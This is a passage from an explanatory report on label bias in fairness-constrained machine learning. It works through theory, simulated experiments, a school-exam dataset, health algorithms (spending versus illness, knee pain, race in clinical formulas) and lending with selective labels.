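Equal opportunity has its own weakness, since it depends on the label errors running in one direction. If the record also lists 10% of B's true negatives as positive, B has 300 recorded positives. The best rule says yes to 230 of them, and that 77% rate no longer matches A's 90%. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, studied errors in both directions at rates that differ by group. They showed that a constraint that ignores this noise can make a model both less accurate and less fair, and they proposed correcting both the measure of error and the constraint.

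Fairness measurements go wrong in the same way as fairness constraints. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) added artificial bias to real student records and compared each fairness measure on the altered and unaltered versions. Label bias distorted accuracy and equalized odds but not demographic parity, which doesn't use labels. Selectively leaving out students distorted all the measures.

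### Why moving a cut-off can help

Sharma and Deshpande's proof helps explain why the theorem holds. If mislabelling is the only fault, it multiplies the recorded chance of a positive label for everyone in B by 1 − ν. In the example, people with a true chance of 90% appear to have 45%, and people with a true chance of 10% appear to have 5%. They are still ranked in the right order, but everyone in B now falls below the usual 50% cut-off. The constraint forces the developer to lower B's cut-off to between 5% and 45%, which restores the right decisions. When the labels are correct, lowering the cut-off like this reduces accuracy.

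Sharma and Deshpande used this argument to extend the theorem. In their version, the chance that an outcome departs from the best rule can differ from person to person, as long as it stays under some limit below one half and the base rates remain equal. They also showed that, in Blum and Stangl's original setting, the constraint recovers the best rule only if the two inequalities hold.

The guarantee is weaker for realistic populations, where many people have a chance near one half of either outcome. Sharma and Deshpande compare the constrained model with a best rule that may decline to decide uncertain cases, and they guarantee agreement only on the cases that rule decides. If similar bias enters the data repeatedly, recovery may be possible for only a limited number of rounds. They add that such simple models of bias cannot truthfully represent historical and social bias.

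### Reweighting

Reweighting can achieve the same result without a constraint. A developer who believes the base rates are equal can give B's recorded positives more weight until they make up the same share as in A. In the worked example, each of these positives must count three times. Among the people in B who should get a yes, the weighted count is then 675 positives to 275 negatives, and among the others it is 75 to 475, so the trained model makes the right decision for both.

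Blum and Stangl prove that this works for mislabelling alone and for missing positives alone, but it can fail when the two faults occur together. In one of their examples, features predict outcomes perfectly and a quarter of each group is positive. Two thirds of B's negatives are then lost from the data, and half of its positives are mislabelled as negative. If B began with 600 negatives and 200 positives, its data now contain 300 recorded negatives and 100 recorded positives. A quarter are still positive, as in A, so the developer sees nothing to correct, even though slightly more mislabelling would lead training to reject all of B.

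Jiang and Nachum (2020) developed a more general version in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*. They assume that the true labels satisfy some chosen fairness condition, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. If that condition is demographic parity, the bias must have multiplied the odds of a positive label by the same factor for every member of a group. Weighting the training examples suitably can reverse this. Their algorithm trains a model with equal weights, measures how far it violates the fairness condition, adjusts the weights and trains again. In their experiments, they repeated this cycle 100 times.

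It's a strong assumption, and even the simple mislabelling in the worked example violates it. Among the people in B who should get a yes, the odds of a positive label fell from 9:1 to 9:11, a factor of 11. Among the others in B, they fell from 1:9 to 1:19, a factor of about two. Giving all of B's positives the same weight still produces the right yes-or-no decisions in this example, but not the right probabilities.

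Jiang and Nachum tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They chose 20% of the training images at random, labelled them all 2, and required each debiased model to predict a 2 about 10% of the time, which is how often 2 appears in the true labels. They then scored the models against the true labels.

| Training method | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| True labels | 97.85% |
| Corrupted labels, no debiasing | 88.18% |
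| Corrupted labels, cut-offs adjusted afterwards | 89.79% |
| Corrupted labels, constraint during training | 94.05% |
| Corrupted labels, Jiang and Nachum's reweighting | 97.00% |

Reweighting recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but the developers had supplied the correct frequency of 2s, and a bank or a court would have to guess the equivalent figure. Jiang and Nachum also tested their method on five standard fairness datasets, where they could measure accuracy only against the recorded labels. On the COMPAS data, reweighting for demographic parity raised the error rate from 31.5% to 35.4%, but because the recorded labels may be biased, we can't tell from this whether the model really became less accurate.

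### Tests with simulated bias

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) criticised researchers for citing label bias as a reason to build fair models and then overlooking it when testing them. To test against unbiased labels, they generated artificial data in which the true outcome did not depend on group membership, then corrupted the labels to varying degrees. They compared ordinary training with three methods that push a model towards demographic parity. One was reweighting. The other two penalised any difference between the groups' average predictions, one on the training data and the other on a separate set of unlabelled cases.

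When Wick and colleagues scored the models on the corrupted labels, the fairer ones sometimes did worse, as most earlier studies had found. On the true labels the fairer models did better than ordinary training, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias. (The score was F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found, averaged here over both classes.)

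They got the same result from the COMPAS records after treating recorded reoffending as the truth, adding artificial label bias, and selecting test cases so that the groups had equal base rates.

A second experiment kept label bias at 20% and made positive cases from the disadvantaged group increasingly rare in the training data. The two methods that measured parity on the training data overcorrected, so their models became unfair to the other group and lost accuracy. The method that used unlabelled cases avoided this because those cases still represented the population.

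*Fair Learning with Biased Labels* (2026) goes further, calling observed accuracy the wrong target. It attributes part of the usual trade-off to a "category error" between what researchers observe and what they want to know. Its method assumes that group-dependent noise has corrupted the labels. Because the exact noise is unknown, the method optimises for the worst case, which amounts to minimising the error on the recorded labels minus a correction with an explicit formula. On partly simulated data, the method improved both accuracy and fairness over unconstrained training when scored against the unbiased labels.

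### Unequal base rates and uneven errors

All these successes depend on the constraint holding, or nearly holding, in the real world. When Wick and colleagues left the COMPAS base rates unequal, demographic parity at first lowered accuracy on the labels they treated as true, and raised it only after they had added a lot of label bias.

The same is true in the worked example if the best rule accepts 30% of B instead of 50% and nothing else changes. B now has 340 people who should be accepted, and the rule accepts 270 of them, or 79%, against 90% in A. The best rule therefore violates equal opportunity even when the labels are perfect, and the way to comply that loses the least accuracy is to reject some people in A who should be accepted. With correct labels, the constraint lowers accuracy from 90% to 86.5%. When half of the people in B who should be accepted are mislabelled, unconstrained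 training produces a model that rejects everyone in B and has a true accuracy of 84%, so the same constraint raises accuracy to 86.5%. A somewhat wrong constraint can therefore still improve accuracy when the labels are very wrong, but a developer would need to know roughly how wrong each one is.

Errors that depend on features can do more damage, because they change how people rank in the record. Suppose base rates are equal again, and the 500 people in B who should get a yes are divided between two neighbourhoods, North and South, with 225 true positives in each. The record now lists every positive in North as negative but is correct for South. As before, half of the 50 positives among the rest of B are mislabelled, so the record still misses half of B's positives.

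Without the constraint, the trained model accepts everyone in South and rejects everyone in North, with a true accuracy of 85%. It accepts 225 of B's 250 recorded positives, or 90%, the same rate as in A. The model therefore already satisfies equal opportunity, so adding the constraint changes nothing, even though the model rejects every qualified person in North.

Demographic parity lowers true accuracy to 80%, although it makes the groups' acceptance rates equal. It requires the developer to accept another 250 people in B. In the recorded labels, nobody in North is positive, but 5% of the people who should be rejected are. The best fit to those labels is therefore to accept 250 of the people who should be rejected and reject everyone in North.

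Some label errors that depend on features do less harm. Legast and colleagues created label bias by subtracting points from the disadvantaged group's grades, with a little random noise, before applying the pass mark. Students just above the mark lost their pass while the best students kept theirs, so the ranking within the group stayed mostly the same. When the models were scored on the unaltered records, fairness and accuracy did not conflict in their experiments. They deliberately chose datasets in which men and women passed at nearly the same rate.

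### The school data

In every test so far, the researchers added the label errors themselves. Lenders (2024) warns in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* that developers who simulate bias tend to build in the assumptions behind their own method, which makes their results too optimistic. The main exception is a dataset that Lenders and Calders (2022) presented in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*. It has two labels for each of 856 secondary-school students, half of them girls. One label is whether the student passed an exam, and the other comes from people's guesses.

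Lenders recruited participants through social media and survey-exchange websites. Each participant saw eight student profiles, which included facts such as study time and alcohol consumption and a first name that indicated the student's sex. Participants ranked the students and predicted their grades. Some first saw material that encouraged a stereotype, such as two boys with low grades and a girl with a high one, because a preliminary study had found that this could strengthen bias against boys.

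To turn the rankings into labels, Lenders marked each participant's bottom two students as failing and the top two as passing, and kept the real result for the middle four. 84% of the girls and 81% of the boys actually passed. Among the students who passed, the biased labels mark 30% of the boys and 15% of the girls as failing.

These errors are messier than those in the theorem. They affect both groups and go in both directions. A quarter of the girls who failed, for example, are labeled as passing. The errors also depend on features such as study time and drinking. Of the 272 students who studied less than two hours a week, 94 passed but are labeled as failing. Among the heaviest drinkers, girls who had passed were slightly more likely than boys who had passed to be labeled as failing, but there were far more boys in that category. Part of the bias against boys therefore came from what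 participants thought of drinkers.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) ran the main test of debiasing on these data in *ABCFair*, a benchmark of ten debiasing methods. They trained neural networks on the human guesses, applied the methods at several strengths, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. They then scored the same models against both the guesses and the real exam results. As fairness increased, accuracy fell when measured against the guesses but rose when measured against the exam results. The methods that had looked best on the guesses did worse than the others on the exam results. They describe the exam results as less biased rather than unbiased, since some bias probably affects exams too.

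This is the best evidence that the theorem's conclusion can hold for errors people really make, but the conditions were favourable. Boys and girls passed at nearly the same rate, so a constraint that equalises pass rates came close to matching the true rates.

Lenders's own test of four methods on the same data was less encouraging. She also trained on the biased labels and scored against the exam results. One method relabels students near the pass mark, and another imposes demographic parity during training. Both made pass rates more equal but were less accurate than no debiasing. She calls this a form of window dressing, because more boys passed but not necessarily the right ones. A third method kept acceptable accuracy but left much of the gap in place. The fourth finds similar students with different labels and corrects those labels before training. It did well with logistic regression,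 a simple statistical model, and less well with other models.

Equal pass rates might not be enough, as the example of the two neighbourhoods suggests. Participants often failed boys who seemed lazy. A model trained on their guesses learns to rank such boys low, so a developer who then has to pass more boys will start with the ones who seem diligent. A method that looks for individual wrong labels has a better chance of passing the boys who were wrongly failed for seeming lazy.

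The two tests used different models and mostly different methods, and Defrance and colleagues also treated parents' education as a sensitive feature, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Both tests used the same 856 students and the same kind of labels, which were guesses by volunteers who knew a few facts about each student and had nothing at stake.

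## What have health studies found about biased labels?

Health researchers have found label bias that arose naturally in records hospitals were using to decide who got care. In the best-documented case, the remedy was to predict illness instead of spending. Researchers can check health records against laboratory results, X-rays and patients' own reports. Those checks make a strong case against using spending to measure need, but they don't settle whether medical formulas should include a patient's race.

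### Spending as a measure of need

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, to predict a patient's medical spending in the following year. It does not use race. At the hospital they worked with, scores above the 97th percentile automatically identified patients for the care programme, and scores above the 55th prompted their doctors to consider enrolling them. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

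The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked calibration against the recorded label, spending, would have passed the algorithm. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

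Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. Less of the spending on Black patients went to inpatient surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors perceive Black patients.

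According to the paper's abstract, remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure comes from a simulation. Wherever a White patient above the 97th percentile had fewer chronic conditions than a Black patient below it, the researchers swapped them, and they continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation relies on each patient's actual illnesses during the year, which a hospital can't know when it chooses whom to help. The researchers' illness model had to predict them, so the 26.7% Black share of its top group is a more realistic guide to what a hospital could achieve. (Its baseline is the researchers' own cost model, not the commercial algorithm's 17.7%.)

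The researchers also trained a third model to predict avoidable costs, meaning those of emergency visits and hospital stays. Of the patients it ranked in the top 3%, 21.0% were Black. This top 3% accounted for 21.5% of all avoidable costs, while the total-cost model's top 3% accounted for 18.7%. Care programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so a hospital had a reason to change the label even if its only goal was to save money.

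### Why a new target is not a quota

A quota could also have put more Black patients in the programme. The hospital would set each group's share of places and then fill them, presumably still from the top of the cost ranking. A Black patient who spends little because she can't get to a doctor would stay near the bottom of that ranking even with a quota.

When a hospital changes the target, it decides only what to predict. The share of selected patients who are Black then depends on how ill patients are, and it would fall if White patients became sicker. White patients who are ill but have low bills also move up the list.

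Obermeyer and colleagues compared the enrolled patients, who were 1.3% of the sample, with the patients four other rules would have chosen to fill the same number of places.

| How the places are filled | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar cost scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
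| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar cost scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted costs | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Among patients with similar cost scores, choosing by predicted illness captures nearly twice as many chronic conditions as choosing at random, and it raises the Black share of those chosen by almost nine percentage points. Both rules select the same number of people from each band of scores and capture the same share of spending, so the hospital gives up no accuracy about costs. Neither rule sets a target for race. Doctors, who could see the patients' records, did hardly better than random choice within the bands.

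The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later used the hospital study's data to test whether leaving features out can improve predictions of need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used the study's three labels (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions) to test a tool called AEquity, which compares how easily a model learns each label for each group. Data from 1,024 patients, 3% of what was available, were enough to identify which label minimised the bias. That could save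 a hospital time, but the tool can only choose among recorded labels, and all three of these depend on patients getting care.

### Are diagnoses recorded equally?

The count of chronic conditions is also a recorded label. It includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, and doctors may not diagnose Black and White patients equally often. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the count understates those patients' needs, and the real gap at a given score is wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. The real gap is narrower if doctors record more conditions for Black patients who are no sicker than White patients.

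The laboratory results and vital signs, which don't depend on whether a doctor recorded a diagnosis, make the second possibility unlikely. At the same risk score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney results. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar.

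The laboratory results are stronger evidence against the old label than for the new one. The researchers trained the illness model on recorded chronic conditions, not on laboratory results, so it probably still underestimates how sick people with undiagnosed illnesses are. The laboratory results also cover only patients who were tested.

Unequal testing can make a group look healthier than it is. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 with diabetes. Doctors test 80% of group A and 50% of group B, choosing at random, and the test is always right. Undiagnosed patients normally count as not having the disease, so the record shows 160 cases in A and 100 in B. A model trained on this record puts the risk at 16% in A and 10% in B, when it is 20% in both. If the hospital then uses the scores to decide whom to test, group B will get even fewer tests and the next record will miss more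 of its cases.

The missing test results begin as selective labels and become label bias when a developer fills in the blanks as "healthy". In this example, the developer could avoid the problem by using only tested patients, since 160 out of 800 and 100 out of 500 are both 20%. This works only because the doctors chose whom to test at random. Real doctors mostly test people who seem ill, so the tested patients are not typical of their group.

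In the hospital data, Black patients averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year and White patients 4.94, even though Black patients had more active conditions. That is roughly 2.3 visits per condition for Black patients and 4.1 for White patients. Black patients went to emergency departments nearly twice as often. Fewer routine visits give doctors fewer chances to order tests, though these figures don't measure how many illnesses went unnoticed. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, likewise warn that claims and health records can under-report the conditions of people with limited access to care.

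### Knee pain

Researchers can avoid unequal testing by giving everyone the same examination, and avoid relying on a doctor's judgement by asking the patients. A team that included two researchers from the hospital study did both in a study of knee osteoarthritis published in 2021, using data on 4,172 Americans who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Everyone had X-rays of both knees and filled in a questionnaire about pain in each one.

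Black patients reported much more pain, by 10.6 points on the questionnaire's scale. Radiologists normally judge the severity of osteoarthritis with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of the original gap. A doctor might have concluded that the rest came from something outside the knee, such as stress.

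The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the reported pain from the X-ray alone. They used 25,049 images from 2,877 patients for training and tested it on the other 1,295 patients. Among patients with the same predicted pain, the racial gap in reported pain was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43% of the overall gap, nearly five times as much as the radiologists' grade. The score also accounted for 32% of the gap by income, compared with 16% for the grade, and 30% of the gap by education, compared with 8%.

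Part of the 43% could come from the network recognising race. Other networks can infer race from chest X-rays in which no doctor can see any sign of it, and a network that recognised Black patients' knees could predict more pain for them. But the researchers found that the score also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, which shows that it contains real information about knees.

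In a more convincing experiment, the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, or roughly a fifth of the gap. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. The increase could come from features that are more common in Black patients' knees or from recognising race. This remains open because the researchers couldn't tell which features the network used.

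The choice of label could affect who gets surgery. Patients with both severe pain and a severe grade are the most likely candidates for a knee replacement, and 11% of Black patients' knees met both conditions. The figure was 22% when the network's score replaced the grade and the total number of knees counted as severe stayed the same. Nobody has yet tested whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery. Both measures predict an individual's pain poorly. The network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, and the grade explained 10%.

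Medical image labels can also be biased by how annotators draw them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* cites evidence that annotators draw boundaries too tightly or too loosely in low-contrast images, which can include skin lesions on some skin tones. It also cautions that, in a set of real skin images with only one outline each, a gap between lighter and darker skin cannot be attributed to label error alone, because there is no second outline to compare.

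### Race in kidney and lung formulas

Many medical formulas include the patient's race. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) argued that such adjustments may direct more attention or resources to white patients than to minority patients. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. Medical societies have removed it from formulas for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies refused to remove it from calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures, judging that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients.

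The kidney formula uses the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well the kidneys filter. The older versions gave a Black patient a higher estimate than a White patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level. A Black patient therefore needed a worse blood result to qualify to see a specialist or join the transplant list, and the new formula removes that difference. The dispute also affects how to read the hospital study, because if the old adjustment was correct, something other than kidney disease explains part of Black patients' higher creatinine. This objection doesn't apply to their higher blood pressure.

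Lung function is a harder case, because removing race from the formula adds a new assumption. In the standard test, a patient breathes out as hard as possible, and a machine measures the volume of air in the first second. Doctors compare this with the volume expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Equations published in 2012 had separate expected values for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. The American and European societies for lung medicine now recommend a single set of equations from 2022, which gives the four groups equal weight.

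The doctor wants to know how much air the patient would breathe out if nothing had harmed their lungs. Doctors can't measure that in a patient who is already ill, so they estimate it with equations based on tests of healthy volunteers. If Black volunteers had grown up with dirtier air or worked in dustier jobs, the "normal" value for Black people already reflects some lung damage. The race-specific equations fit the volunteers better, and the new equations are deliberately miscalibrated within each racial group. Whether the new equations are closer to the truth depends on how much of the gap between racial groups comes from harmful exposure.

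Adibi and Sadatsafavi used survey data on 9,878 American adults to measure how far the new equations moved each group's expected value from its old level towards the White level. The value for Black adults moved 62% of the way, as if social and environmental harm caused 62% of the gap. The value for Asian adults moved 39% of the way. An earlier study by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others estimated that such harm actually caused about 26% of the gap for Black adults and 7% for Asian adults.

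By those estimates, the old equations set the expected value for Black adults too low by 26% of the gap, and the new ones set it too high by 36%. For example, a hypothetical Black woman breathes out 2.8 litres. The old equations predict 3.5 litres for her and 4.0 litres for a White woman of the same age and height.

| Basis for the expected value | Expected volume | Her result as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
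| Old equation for Black patients | 3.50 litres | 80% |
| 26% of the gap comes from harm | 3.63 litres | 77% |
| New equation (62% of the gap) | 3.81 litres | 73% |
| Old equation for White patients | 4.00 litres | 70% |

The 26% is also uncertain. A survey covers only the exposures in its questions, so this kind of estimate may count unrecorded harm as natural difference.

The new equations make Black patients' lungs look worse and White patients' look better. More Black patients will therefore get a diagnosis, a higher severity rating, stronger drugs, priority for a transplant or disability payments. But some jobs, such as firefighting, and some lung cancer operations require a minimum result, so more Black people may be turned down for them. In 1978, US workplace regulators required a race adjustment for cotton workers to stop employers from rejecting Black applicants.

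Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that one score can't serve both treatment and hiring. Several studies have found that Black and White patients who exhale the same raw volume of air have about the same risk of dying, which supports ignoring race when deciding on treatment. But scores that predict the same risk regardless of race will differ on average by race, so an employer with a single cut-off will reject more Black applicants. This is a version of the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

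Some researchers have compared the equations by how well they predict later illness or death. This can be misleading, as Adibi and Sadatsafavi show with a deliberately absurd equation that assigns everyone the same expected volume, whatever their age, sex or height. They measured each equation's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome gets a worse score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. For death within ten years, the AUC was 0.604 for the race-specific equations, 0.640 for the new ones and 0.787 for the absurd one. The absurd equation probably scored highest because older people breathe out less air and are more likely to die. Death is a reliably recorded label, but the equations aren't meant to predict it.

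### When including race helps

Zink and colleagues studied a case in which the faulty data were an input to the model. Family history is a standard predictor of colorectal cancer, but some people know little about their relatives' illnesses. The study followed 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, most of them from community health centres in the US South. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of this cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet they were slightly more likely to develop the cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). After adjustment for age, a reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of the cancer among White participants, but with no difference in odds among Black participants.

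A model without race treats the answer "no family history" the same for everyone, so it underestimates risk for people whose relatives' cancers went unrecorded. Zink and colleagues compared a model without race to one that included race and let the effect of family history differ by race. The first predicted too little cancer for Black participants and too much for White participants, and the second was better calibrated for both groups. Black participants were 69.1% of the sample, but they made up 66.1% of the higher-risk half under the first model and 74.4% under the second. If doctors used these scores to decide whom to screen, removing race would mean screening fewer Black patients. The second model barely improved the ranking of patients, with the AUC among Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

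Poor family-history data can explain only a little of this shift. In the second model, Black participants who reported no family history had 38% higher odds of cancer than similar White participants. A real family history raises the odds by about 80% in this model. If 8.4% of Black participants had one, the same share as White participants reported, and none of them reported it, the "no history" group's risk would be only about 7% higher. Zink and colleagues acknowledge other causes, including unequal screening, access to care and environment. Race seems to be a proxy for all of these.

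Including race helps here only if the cancer label is accurate. Zink and colleagues used surveys, cancer registries and death records, and their results held under other definitions of the outcome. They warn that race adjustments may not help when a model learns from a biased label. In the diabetes example, a model given each patient's group would learn that group B had less diabetes.

### Fairness penalties in clinical models

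Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested fairness constraints on 25 combinations of medical database, outcome and sensitive attribute, such as race, sex or age. They trained each model to minimise

average prediction error + λ × (violation of the fairness condition)

and increased λ to enforce the condition more strictly. The conditions were versions of demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds that compare the groups' whole distributions of predicted risk, not just the decisions at one cut-off. Nearly everywhere, the penalties made the models perform worse on several measures within the groups themselves. Their effects on calibration and on the ranking of patients across groups varied from case to case.

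Pfohl and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that fairness constraints harm clinical models, but they scored the models against observed outcomes. They warn that fairness measures can mislead when the observed outcome is a biased proxy for what the model is meant to predict. Some clinical outcomes are much more prone to this bias than others. Hospitals rarely record a death incorrectly, but readmission depends partly on whether a patient can get back to hospital.

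Even with biased labels, some losses would be real. Suppose a hospital misses some of one group's cases at random, so that a share m of the patients recorded as healthy are really ill. The missed patients resemble the recorded cases, so a model ranks a recorded case above a missed one only half the time. Within that group,

recorded AUC = (1 − m) × true AUC + m/2

If sick people are missed at random and make up 20% of those recorded as healthy in a group, a true AUC of 0.80 appears as 0.74, and a true AUC of 0.75 appears as 0.70. Both figures are too low, but the more accurate model still scores higher. A penalty that lowers the recorded AUC within the group has therefore also made the model worse at finding the sick people in it.

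A worse fit between predicted and recorded risks is harder to interpret, because a model that predicted the true risks would also fit the faulty record badly. The ranking argument also fails if the hospital misses some kinds of patients more than others, such as those who rarely see a doctor. A model that correctly ranked these patients as high-risk would have a lower AUC on the recorded labels.

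## Is loan default a fair measure of who can repay?

Loan default is a better label than medical spending, because a missed payment is a real event that costs the lender money. Its main weakness is that lenders see defaults only among the people they approved. Lenders also know less about some applicants than others. A lender that equalises approvals without fixing either problem may well lose money.

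### What a default label records

Credit scores typically treat a borrower as in default once a payment is 90 days late. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, chose the same definition for their study of mortgage applicants after comparing several. Counting every missed card payment would have caught more of the people who later defaulted on a mortgage, but also many more who never did.

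Whether someone defaults depends on the loan as well as the borrower. A three-year loan of $10,000 costs $323 a month at 10% interest and $425 a month at 30%. Someone who can spare $350 a month will repay at 10% and default at 30%. A lender that allows a payment holiday after a job loss may prevent a default that a stricter lender would record. Blattner and Nelson cite research showing that online lenders still give different groups different terms. If one group pays higher rates, those rates probably cause some of its extra defaults.

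Some lenders don't report missed payments to the credit bureaus, the companies that compile credit histories. A group that borrows more from these lenders will look safer than it is, so errors in default records don't always count against disadvantaged groups. Cleaning the records can introduce errors too. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) found that filtering out default labels that a model had little confidence in removed real defaults, and at different rates for different income levels.

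Default may also be the wrong target for the lender. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom that assigned applications to loan officers roughly at random. Because some officers were more lenient than others, the researchers could estimate how profitable borderline applicants were. If officers treat two groups alike, borderline applicants should be equally profitable in both. Long-run profits showed bias against immigrants and older applicants, but the short-run measure that the company used to judge its officers showed no sign of it.

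In a hypothetical example, a lender earns $100 on a first loan if the customer repays and loses $300 if the customer defaults. Customers of one type default 10% of the time and never return, so each brings an expected $60. Customers of another type default 15% of the time, so their first loan brings an expected $40, but later loans add an average of $60, for a total of $100. An officer judged on first loans will prefer the first type, even though the second is worth more to the lender.

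Dobbie and colleagues found that a lending rule based on predicted long-run profit could raise profits and remove the bias. As in the hospital study, a better target helped both the institution and the people it had overlooked. But long-run profit is not the same as ability to repay, and a customer who keeps renewing expensive loans may be profitable for the lender without being better off.

### Outcomes only for approved borrowers

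Selective labels can preserve a lender's past mistakes, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022). Upstart, an online lending platform, trains its model only on loans that it approved and the applicants accepted. If an earlier version of the model rated some safe applicants as risky, Upstart refused them, so it has no repayment data from them to correct the error.

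*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proved that a model trained on a prejudiced lender's loans can favour the group the lender was prejudiced against, an effect it calls "bias reversal". If the lender holds that group to a stricter standard, the members it approves are safer than they look on paper, and the model learns this from their repayments.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants with identical files. The loan officer also interviews them and learns things that never enter the data. In each group, the officer identifies 200 people with a 95% chance of repaying, 300 with an 85% chance and 500 with a 60% chance, so the true average chance is 74.5% in both groups. The officer approves anyone in A with a chance above 80%, but requires at least 90% in B. The officer therefore approves 500 people in A, of whom 445 repay, and 200 in B, of whom 190 repay.

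| What a developer trains the model to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, using approved applicants only | 89% | 95% |
| The officer's approval, using all applicants | 50% | 20% |
| Repayment, counting refused applicants as defaulters | 44.5% | 19% |

All three models are based on the same officer and applicants, but the one in the top row favours B, while the other two reproduce the officer's prejudice.

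The proof follows the same steps as the example. Let μ be the true repayment rate for people with a given file, and let u be the amount by which the interview moves one person's chance above or below μ. The officer approves people whose chance μ + u is at least some bar c. A model trained on approved applicants therefore predicts

μ + (average u among people with u ≥ c − μ)

The prediction is 74.5% + 14.5% for group A and 74.5% + 20.5% for group B. Raising the bar for a group raises the second term, because only people with better interviews get through.

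Both predictions are too high, and the one for B is further from the truth. A lender that relied on it and approved all 1,000 people in B would expect 50 defaults and get 255. Bias reversal therefore helps the group at first, but the lender will probably correct the error once it sees the new defaults. Conversely, if an officer had been lenient towards a group, a model trained on that officer's loans would rate the group as riskier than if the officer had applied an even standard.

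The result requires that the outcome be missing for refused applicants, that the decision-maker hold one group to a different standard, and that the decision-maker use information the model lacks, such as the interview. Without the interview, everyone with the same file would have the same known chance of repaying, and approval would add no information about them. Under fairly mild assumptions, the result still holds if the officer makes random mistakes. Rambachan and Roth assume that the outcome is recorded without bias, and they warn that other kinds of discrimination, such as acting on stereotypes, may lead to different conclusions.

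Their theorem also assumes the model can use group membership, which US lenders generally may not do. If nothing in the example's files distinguished A from B, the model would pool the 700 approved applicants and predict 91% for everyone, so B would gain no advantage over A. If other features revealed the group perfectly, the reversal would be as large as when the model uses group membership directly. Rambachan and Roth show that when features only partly reveal the group, the gap between groups can move in either direction.

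Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of more than 350,000 police searches in New York, where whether someone carried contraband is known only if the police searched them. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the information hidden from the model, then deleted searches to imitate officers with increasing bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on search outcomes placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Models trained to predict searches, or to treat people who were not searched as carrying nothing, placed more African Americans in that half. The simulation confirms the mathematics on realistic data, but because they created the bias themselves, it doesn't measure how often lenders or police officers behave this way.

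Missing outcomes also undermine fairness checks. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay. Among approved borrowers that rate is 100% in every group by definition, so a lender that checks only its own borrowers will always pass, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out. Lenders can fill the gap by predicting what refused applicants would have done, but errors in those predictions can then create or hide a disparity. For the share of each group able to repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

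measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀)

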